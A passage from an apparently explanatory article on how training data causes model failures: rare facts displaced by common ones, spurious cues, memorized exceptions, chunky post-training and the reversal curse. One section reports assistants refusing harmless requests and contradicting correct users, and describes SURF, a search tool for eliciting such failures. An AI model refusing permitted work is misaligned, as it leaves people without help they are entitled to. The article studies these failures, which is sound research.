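| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
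| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |

The largest models have the highest averages, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model have the same number of parameters, yet their averages differ by 6.6 points. That is more than the difference between the largest and smallest Pythia models, even though the largest is over 17 times the size of the smallest. Pythia's average barely changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

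The models also differed in batch size, the number of examples behind each parameter update. The 2025 appendix gives a batch size of 16 for the Pythia and Phi models and 1 for the models with six or seven billion parameters, so those larger models made 16 times as many updates per pass over the data. Any effect of model size therefore can't be separated from the effect of this difference.

Huang and colleagues tested one model family at one batch size. The larger models began to displace rare facts sooner but also recovered faster, so which size looks worse depends on when training stops.

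Finished models have had far more training, but on data that no experimenter controlled. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40 to 70 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive, because about half of the wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if popularity made no difference.

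*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) tested the effect of model size more directly by asking 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checking whether the references existed. Larger models did better, and their correct references included more of the less-cited literature. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. In a formula fitted to 16 of the models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with the same improvement as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of publications on a topic.

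The most striking case of one item crowding out others came from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, one of the smallest models. Eight of the nine references it gave on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

These results are correlational and cover only references. They do not measure R, since Smith and colleagues did not compare matched pairs of common and rare facts. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that larger models lose more of the less common facts. But size did not remove the disadvantage of rare topics. The largest model with a published size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

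### Recovering the displaced fact

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. They call it CoDA, short for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge. It masks one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without that word. If the predictions barely change, the model may be ignoring the word. CoDA then ranks each plausible answer y by how much the word raises its probability:

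log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

Suppose a model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 60 percent and the singer Hyon Song-wol 10 percent when the prompt includes "singer", but 80 percent and 1 percent when it doesn't. Ordinary decoding picks Kim Jong Un. CoDA gives him a score of ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 and Hyon Song-wol a score of ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30, so it picks her. CoDA considers only answers with at least 1 percent of the top answer's probability, to exclude those that are merely odd.

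CoDA raised the share of exactly correct answers on the researchers' synthetic statements from 21.6 to 49.5 percent for Mistral and from 20.8 to 46.8 percent for Llama 2. It also raised Llama 2's score from 28.8 to 41.9 percent on MemoTrap, which asks for familiar proverbs with an unfamiliar last word, and from 8.5 to 26.8 percent on NQ-Swap, where a passage gives a different answer from the one the model is likely to have memorised. Scores on five standard tests of general ability changed little, with small losses on two and small gains on three.

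Only the synthetic results help show whether the model had stored the rare fact, because MemoTrap and NQ-Swap put the needed information in the prompt. The synthetic answers are random tokens, which the model could hardly work out or guess, and CoDA adds no information and changes no parameters. So where CoDA produced the right answer, the parameters must already have connected it with the distinguishing word, but too weakly for ordinary decoding to produce it. For the half of the answers that stayed wrong, the model may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but CoDA failed to recover it.

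Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different method. In a few selected cases, they removed connections from a fine-tuned model, keeping those most sensitive to the distinguishing words. The reduced model then gave the rare answer instead of the common one the full model had given.

Greater imbalance makes recovery harder. With an earlier version of the method, Zhang and colleagues cut Llama 2's hallucination rate on random tokens by 32 percent at an imbalance of 10:1 but by only 14 percent at 100:1. Adding copies of the rare statement to the training data would reduce the imbalance, but this requires knowing which facts compete. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to list them all for a large body of text.

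In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that much stronger models had stored but couldn't access. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, gave each model the text leading up to each fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. They counted a stored fact as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it correctly without that context. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the original sentence.

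Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed, so its difficulty with less popular facts was mostly in recalling them rather than storing them. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training, and the experiment did not establish that a more common fact had displaced each missing one.

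The same study may help explain why the problem can seem worse in larger models. A larger model can have more facts it cannot recall simply because it has stored more. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share it had stored but could not recall grew, peaking at 33 percent even when the model could reason before answering.

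In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues found a gain of 20 percentage points on stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 11 points on those from the most-viewed pages.

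## How correct labels can teach the wrong cue

In the overshadowing experiments, models ignored the word that made a prompt different, but a model can also rely on something it should ignore. If most pictures of ducks show water, a network may learn to recognise ducks by the water, even though every label is correct. The water is then a spurious cue, a feature that often appears with the right answer in training but does not determine it.

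Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image set called Waterbirds to measure this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled each picture "waterbird" or "landbird" based only on the bird's species. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds were on water and 95 percent of landbirds were on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land.

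The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3 percent. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0 percent. The average can stay high despite poor results on a small group because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of that set, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

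Other data gave similar results. On celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, where few of the blond people were men, accuracy was 94.8 percent on average but 41.1 percent on the worst group. A language model that judged whether two sentences contradict each other scored 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent on its worst group. It used words such as "never" as a cue because they often appeared in contradictions.

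Researchers still test methods on Waterbirds, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the dataset were labelled as waterbirds because their species have similar names. But models also learn the wrong cue in artificial tasks whose labels are correct by construction.

### When the true feature predicts every label

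Sometimes the cue carries information that the intended feature lacks, as the surgical ink did for the skin-cancer classifier, so using the cue improves predictions on data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind between reliance on the cue and test loss. This explanation does not fit Waterbirds well, because the bird itself determines the label and the background adds no information.

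Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple functions before complicated ones. For example, a patch of blue may be easier to detect than the shape of a beak. This explains what a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the better feature later.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether the failure would survive without either of these causes. They considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

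- The true feature predicts every label perfectly.
- The true feature has the same distribution in training and in use.
- Among cases with the same label, the cue is independent of the true feature.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The model receives the true feature and the cue as separate inputs and does not have to disentangle them.

They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so neither feature is more complicated than the other. Even so, they found two ways that training can make a classifier rely on the cue.

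### A worked example of statistical skew

The simplest task of this kind has a label y of +1 or −1 and a true feature equal to y. The cue equals 2y in 90 percent of cases (the majority) and −2y in the other 10 percent (the minority). The model's score is

w₁ · (true feature) + w₂ · (cue)

and it predicts +1 if the score is positive. The margin of a case is y times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

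Training starts with both weights at zero. The first step of gradient descent then moves each weight in proportion to half the average of y times its feature. For the true feature this is ½ · 1 = 0.5. For the cue it is ½ · (0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 2) = 0.8. With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.5, 0.8), and a minority case with y = 1 scores

0.5 · 1 + 0.8 · (−2) = 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1

The model gets the minority case wrong. It gets a majority case with y = 1 right, with a score of 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. The true feature is always right and the cue is right only 90 percent of the time, but the cue gained the larger weight because its values are twice as large.

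Further training corrects this. The minority cases now have a high loss, so they have a larger effect on the weight updates. After nine steps the model classifies them correctly, but with a margin of only 0.01, compared with 3.02 for the majority.

If training continued forever, reliance on the cue would disappear. When some set of weights classifies every case correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for weights of a fixed overall size. Here the majority cases have a margin of w₁ + 2w₂ and the minority cases w₁ − 2w₂, so the smallest margin is w₁ − 2|w₂|. Any weight on the cue, positive or negative, reduces this margin, so the maximum-margin solution puts no weight on it.

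But the approach is extremely slow. The weight on the cue settles near ln(9)/4, or 0.55, rather than returning to zero, because at that value the effects of the majority and minority examples cancel out. The cue matters less over time only because the weight on the true feature keeps growing, roughly as ln(0.6t) after t steps. The cue's contribution to the score falls to a tenth of the true feature's after about 100,000 steps, and to a twentieth after about 6 billion.

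Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure statistical skew. They prove that when the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight, the ratio between the two contributions shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The ratio is larger when the cue and label are more strongly correlated, and zero when they are uncorrelated. Their proof covers linear classifiers trained in infinitely small steps on the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss.

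They also tested the effect in neural networks. One training set contained each image twice, once with the cue agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. For the other set, they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones by 10 to 1. This added no new images and left the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained on the second set still relied more on the cue, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, so the imbalance alone was enough to cause the difference.

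### Geometric skew

The maximum-margin solution may itself use the cue. In the worked example, the true feature has the same strength in every case, but in real images its strength varies, and a larger set contains more difficult images.

We can also describe the maximum-margin solution as the set of weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm needed to classify handwritten digits and found that it grew with the number of images. Classifying only the few minority cases by the true feature therefore takes a much smaller norm than classifying every case that way, a difference they call geometric skew. As a result, the maximum-margin solution uses the cue for most of the majority and adds a small correction for the minority.

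Let r be the norm needed for the minority alone divided by the norm needed for all cases, using only the true features. If the cue is +1 or −1, they prove that its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_cue ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the cue has a weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers a case's margin by at least 1.6, which turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong. If r is 1, the upper limit is zero and the model does not use the cue.

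The theorem assumes the five conditions and a linear classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that norms grow with the size of the data but did not derive this growth. They show that, within this class of tasks, the failure disappears when neither skew is present. They expect real networks to have other failures.

### How memorizing the exceptions removes the correction

In the worked example, the minority cases corrected the model because it could not fit them without using the true feature. A model with more inputs can memorize them instead.

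Suppose the training set has ten cases, nine from the majority and one from the minority. Give each case a private feature that equals 4 for that case and 0 for every other, like an oddly shaped branch in one photograph. New cases have none of these features. The maximum-margin solution changes as follows:

| | Without private features | With private features |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the true feature | 1 | 0.253 |
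| Weight on the cue | 0 | 0.213 |
| Margin of the minority case in training | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of a new majority case | 1 | 0.68 |
| Margin of a new minority case | 1 | −0.17 |

The model still classifies all ten training cases correctly, but it misclassifies every new minority case. It gets the minority training case right by giving that case's private feature a weight of 0.293, which adds 4 · 0.293 = 1.17 to a margin that would otherwise be −0.17. Training selects this solution because its squared weights add up to only about 0.25, compared with 1 for using the true feature alone.

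*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect with ordinary random noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 cases with a true feature that always matched the label, a cue ten times as large that matched it 90 percent of the time, and 298 noise features. The model classified all the training data correctly. On new data where the cue matched the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, even after 50,000 passes over the training data. The training loss was already about a billionth, so further training barely pushed the model towards the true feature.

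They attribute this to margin bias, gradient descent's tendency to find maximum-margin solutions. A model can memorize the minority cases by giving the noise features weights that match the noise in those cases. With d noise features, this raises the margins of those cases in proportion to d but disturbs the other cases only in proportion to √d. If there are a hundred times as many noise features, the benefit is a hundred times larger and the disturbance is ten times larger.

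Their theorem assumes that the minority is less than a tenth of the data, that there are enough noise features for the minority's size, and that the cue is large enough. With high probability, the cue then contributes more to the maximum-margin solution than the true feature does, and accuracy on new minority cases is no better than chance. The model can have fewer parameters than training cases, as it did in the experiment, because it needs only enough spare capacity to memorize the minority cases.

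Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the role of memorization by training on the same kind of task with and without noise specific to each example. Either way, the model learned the cue first. Without the noise, it then had to use the true feature to fit the minority of examples where the cue failed, and it classified new minority cases correctly. With the noise, it memorized those examples and never switched to the true feature. They prove both outcomes for linear models in the limit of very large training sets, provided the model learns the cue fast enough. They compare memorizing the exceptions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles for the planets that did not fit.

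This differs from the overshadowing experiments in which further training recovered the rare facts. The rare statements in those experiments still had a high loss, whereas the loss on exceptions is close to zero once a model has memorized them.

Larger models can memorize more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured how model size affects error on the worst-performing group. They gave each group equal total weight in the loss, which ought to keep a model from performing poorly on the minority. On the celebrity portraits, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent on new pictures. Networks large enough to fit the training set perfectly had worst-group errors above 60 percent, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of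 26.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the best large model. Without this reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. If the cue is clear and the true feature is noisy, a model that uses the cue has to memorize only the minority of examples in which the cue doesn't match the label, while a model that uses the true feature has to memorize every example in which that feature is unclear. So their theorem assumes that the true feature is imperfect, which it isn't in Puli and colleagues' task. The theorem also assumes a majority of at least 2,000 to 1, although 9 to 1 was enough in their simulations.

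Training aimed at the worst group can help, provided that something also keeps the model from fitting the training set perfectly.

### How the mix of sentences decides the rule

The mix of training examples can determine which of two rules a model learns, even if no example directly contradicts either rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

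The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data contained no questions like this one. Every model scored 100 percent on new questions of the kind it was trained on, so only questions like this one showed which rule it had learned.

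The researchers kept these training questions the same and varied a second task, in which the model repeats a statement. Some of these statements use centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In others, the extra clause comes at the end.

Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each mix, each with different random starting parameters. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements to be repeated had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule. Repeating a statement does not show how to turn it into a question, so the models had no counterexample to the linear rule. But they learned by predicting the next word, and to predict the verb after an interrupting clause, a model has to keep track of the subject before that clause. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree structure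 does this more efficiently than a rule based on nearby words.

In a second task, models put past-tense sentences into the present, as in "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "peacocks", which gives "smile". When only 5 percent of the training sentences had centre embedding, most models did worse than chance on sentences like this one. As that share rose to 50 percent, most models came to follow the hierarchical rule.

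The share of centre-embedded sentences, or complexity, thus determined which rule the models learned, and the number of distinct sentence structures, or diversity, determined whether they learned a general rule at all. With fewer than 5 structures among the centre-embedded statements, models memorized the patterns and could not handle new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between about 5 and 20, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions rose and fell during training, and the outcome varied with the random seed.

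Greater diversity sometimes led models to settle on the linear rule instead of the intended one. This happened when 99 percent of the statements had their extra clause at the end and the remaining 1 percent was made more varied. Mixing the two kinds of statement also made training less stable. The runs that did settle ended at either 100 or 0 percent accuracy on the unfamiliar questions, and two runs on the same mix could end at opposite extremes.

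The models had four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, so the thresholds are unlikely to apply to large language models. The experiment still shows that correct examples of one task can change which rule a model learns for another.

### Chunky post-training

Murray and colleagues found similar failures in finished assistants, including the one that denied that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistake. If the prompts in a chunk also share a style or topic, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with that style or topic. The researchers call this chunky post-training.

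When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model released in 2025, replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most correct sums of small numbers in this way, although it could plainly add them. Its answers depended on the wording of the question, in no obvious pattern. In 20 attempts at each wording, Haiku denied the sum every time for "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?"

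To find such failures, they built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour and the ability to send prompts to a model. It works in rounds:

1. SURF picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "asks for a yes or no answer", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
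2. The model under test answers each prompt, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and the next round picks attributes in proportion to these weights.

An attribute found in two kept prompts that scored 90 and 70 has a weight of 160. If another attribute appears only in a prompt that scored 40, the next round is four times as likely to pick the first attribute. Over several rounds, the search concentrates on the attributes that make the model fail.

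The researchers searched for five behaviours in settings where they were inappropriate: refusing a harmless request, contradicting a correct user, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, writing code, and using mathematics. The table gives the percentage of 75 prompts from each search that produced a failure.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
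| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF selected these prompts because they made the models fail, so the figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100 percent means the search easily found harmless requests that the model refused, but such requests could still be rare. The list of attributes also came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

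Ordinary-looking prompts could cause failures. Sonnet refused to help with a routine function for buying vouchers, apparently because the request contained financial words. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of suggestions such as "If it's sunny, go for a walk" with a computer program. Most of these failures recurred when the researchers rephrased the prompts and sampled many answers. The average failure rates fell only slightly and mostly remained in the tens of percent. Failures were much less common when Claude models received the long system prompts that Anthropic uses in its own products.

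### Tracing failures to the training data

Because Tülu 3's training data is public, Murray and colleagues could look for causes with a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). TURF identifies the feature that makes an answer bad, such as unrequested code, and finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of training answers. It then counts which features are most common in the prompts behind those answers. The most common one that also appears in the failing prompt is the likely trigger.

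Formal vocabulary triggered the unrequested code and accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses come from one collection of coding exercises. Tülu 3 also sometimes credited other companies' models to its own developer, Ai2. The researchers traced this to 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity in a dataset of 940,000.

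Such associations can also lower test scores. In one collection of mathematics problems, 23 percent of the prompts used LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, and 65 percent of the answers used a software package for algebra. In the other mathematics collections, 0.07 percent of the prompts used LaTeX. Tülu 3 cannot run the algebra package, so it sometimes made up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to other problems without changing the problems' meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50 percent more often and got fewer answers right.

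In another test, researchers rewrote logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, which call for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2, which was trained on different data, barely changed.

TURF finds correlations, so the researchers checked some of them by changing the data and retraining. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 training examples. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it. When only some of the solutions in the data contained the phrase, their proportion affected how often the models used it.

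The false denials about inventions also had more than one source in the data. The questions with false premises made denials more common, and so did the rest of the collection they belong to, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. Removing that collection lowered the background rate of false denials. The retrained models still rejected more than 90 percent of the truly false claims, so in this case the repair preserved the behaviour the examples were meant to teach.

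Murray and colleagues conclude that many surprising behaviours reflect unintended patterns in the training data, which developers can in principle fix. They point out that even if somebody checked each part of the dataset, nobody may audit the whole. They also found that neither scale nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the learned associations. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples, showed them to varying degrees. Reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others.

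Their case is strongest for the behaviours they changed by retraining. They could not trace Haiku's arithmetic denials this way because Anthropic does not publish its training data. Some of Tülu 3's failures were also ordinary data errors. For example, it sometimes answered simple questions with short stories because its training data contained such answers, which a careful reviewer would have rejected. The retraining experiments changed the data but not the objective, so a different objective might have taught the intended behaviour from the same examples.

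## Why correctly learned facts may fail to combine

A language model can learn every fact in its training text correctly and still fail to answer questions whose answers follow from those facts. One such failure is the reversal curse, in which a model recalls a fact in only one direction. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" but cannot name Mary Stone's husband. The term covers only questions that the original fact answers, so it does not apply when a model has learned "Mary Stone is a dentist" but cannot tell which dentist a later question means.

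The other failure is the two-hop gap. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) describes a model that can answer who Zinedine's closest friend is (Thierry) and when Thierry was born, but not when Zinedine's closest friend was born. Researchers call Thierry the bridge entity because he connects the two facts without appearing in the question.

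### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Both failures occur when the model has to recall facts from its weights (its parameters). If the prompt contains the sentence about Tom Smith's wife, strong models can often name Mary Stone's husband, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Writing out intermediate steps often fixes the two-hop failure too, because a model that has written "Thierry" only needs to recall one more fact. Most of the experiments below make the model answer immediately, without writing out these steps.

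Smaller models can fail even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested base models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a prompt of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for a birth year. Guessing would score 33.3 percent. Transformers, the standard design for language models, scored about 50 percent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The other designs did no better than guessing. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that small models can mix up who is the father and who is the son even when the prompt states the relationship.

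Larger models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 all the facts it needed in tables. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly without writing any steps. But with the tables in view, the task requires only matching text.

### Why the reverse of a fact stays blank

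Most language models learn to predict text from left to right. For the sentence about Tom Smith, the loss on his wife's name is

−log p(Mary Stone | Tom Smith's wife is)

The answer to the reverse question depends on p(Tom Smith | Mary Stone's husband is), which does not appear in this loss. The model can fit the training sentence equally well whatever that probability is, so whether it can answer the reverse question depends on inductive bias.

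Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, work out what gradient descent does in this situation. They study a one-layer transformer that learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Its weights form a matrix with a column for each input word and a row for each possible answer. To answer a question, the model adds the columns for the person and the relation, then picks the answer with the highest total. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row, but the answer to the reverse question depends on the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row.

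In this model, gradient descent tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that gets every training question right by a margin of at least 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few shared patterns can produce all the columns. A simplified case with one couple and no relation words shows the effect. Call the reverse entry z, and suppose training requires the forward entry to be 1:

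| | Bob's husband-or-wife fact only: input Alice | Input Bob | With "A is A" added: input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer Alice | 0 | z | 1 | z |
| Score for the answer Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the forward fact alone, the nuclear norm is 1 + |z|, where z is the entry in Bob's column. Training never uses that column, so the norm is smallest when z is zero. With many couples, all the entries in the reverse block of the matrix are equal. Ma and colleagues prove that the model then gives every woman the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

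The right half of the table adds two statements, "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Ma and colleagues call such statements an identity bridge. They contain no information about who is married to whom, but they require high scores on the diagonal. For z between 0 and 1, the norm is now

√(z² − 2z + 5)

This is 2.24 when z is 0 and falls to 2 when z is 1, where the two columns are identical and a single pattern can produce both. The solution with the lowest value therefore fills in the reverse entry, although no training example required it.

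Alice and Bob now have equal scores in Bob's column, so the answer depends on the relation. Ma and colleagues assume that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Since "husband" raises the scores of all the men, "wife" raises those of all the women. They prove that the right woman then scores higher than every other answer. In a test with ten couples, the one-layer model learned all the reversals with the identity bridge, but without it the model did about as well as an untrained one.

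### From one layer to a language model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 couples made by pairing real first names at random. Trained only on forward facts, it answered almost none of the reverse questions. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model learned to copy the name in the question, and about 60 percent of the time it gave answers like "The wife of Bob is Bob."

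A rewritten version worked better. For each couple, the training data contained these statements, in question-and-answer form:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model thus learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. To answer the reverse question, it has to apply the second fact to "Bob". Accuracy rose from near zero to about 50 percent, both for couples and for parents and children.

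The rewritten examples give the model more information than a bare "A is A". "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" does not mention Bob, but it shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". The repair also depends on weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and favours solutions with a low nuclear norm. Reverse accuracy was 12 percent with a weight decay of 0.15, 55 percent with 0.30 and 33 percent with 0.45.

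Names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when single-token numbers such as "34" replaced the names, about 50 percent with two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10 percent with three-token names such as "Catalina".

Wang and Sun offer a possible reason. They trained transformers on facts about entities, each represented by its own embedding (a list of adjustable numbers) instead of a name. The models saw some facts in both directions, from which they could learn the rule, and others in only one. On the missing directions, the mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always came first. Wang and Sun used the standard training objective and architecture.

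With ordinary names, a model has to build its representation of a person from pieces of text. Wang and Sun conjecture that this causes two problems. The model may represent Mary Stone differently when it reads her name than when it is about to produce it, so learning a fact about her in one direction doesn't let it recall the fact in the other. And because many names share pieces, an update meant for one Mary also changes the model's representation of others.

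### Objectives that train both directions

Another approach is to change the training objective so that the model also has to predict earlier words from later ones. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies two such objectives. The first, masked language modelling, hides words anywhere in a sentence, and the model restores them using the text on both sides. The second keeps next-word prediction, but the model first sees a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and then predicts the full sentence.

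In each test, the models saw many facts in both directions and the test facts only forwards. Models trained with ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero on the reversed test facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained with the other objectives. In the last column, training never hid the entity that answers the reverse question.

| Test | Masked language model | Next-word prediction with masking | Either, without hiding that entity |
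|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Sentences with nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The zeros show that a model must be trained to predict Tom Smith from Mary Stone, and that access to the text on both sides is not enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on a fact and on its reverse, and found them far apart. A simple classifier given the difference between the two could not reliably distinguish a reversal from a jump to another fact. For models trained with next-word prediction or masking, it confused reversals even with jumps to unrelated facts.

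They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the objectives fix the behaviour without giving the model a single piece of knowledge that it can use in both directions. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two entries may still be connected in a nonlinear way.

Jeon and colleagues explain why the extra entry still works when the word order changes. They analyse masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden words in any order. When training hides the first word of "Power is Knowledge", the model has to predict "Power" from a word to its right. A later question may put "Knowledge" on the left. In their one-layer model, "Knowledge" contributes α·Y to the prediction of "Power", where Y is the stored strength of the link and α is the attention weight from the blank to "Knowledge". Word order changes α but not Y,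 and every training step on the hidden word increases Y. Under some assumptions, the attention scores in the two orders also tend to rise and fall together.

This fits the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. In Y, the link from "Knowledge" to "Power" is a different number from the link from "Power" to "Knowledge".

### Two-hop questions about invented people

A model that knows both facts in the right direction may still fail to combine them. To measure this, Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy. The researchers wrote five versions of every biography, with the details in different orders, and trained GPT-2 on them from scratch. After fine-tuning on questions about single facts, the model answered at least 97 percent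 of them correctly. It scored about 1 percent on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts.

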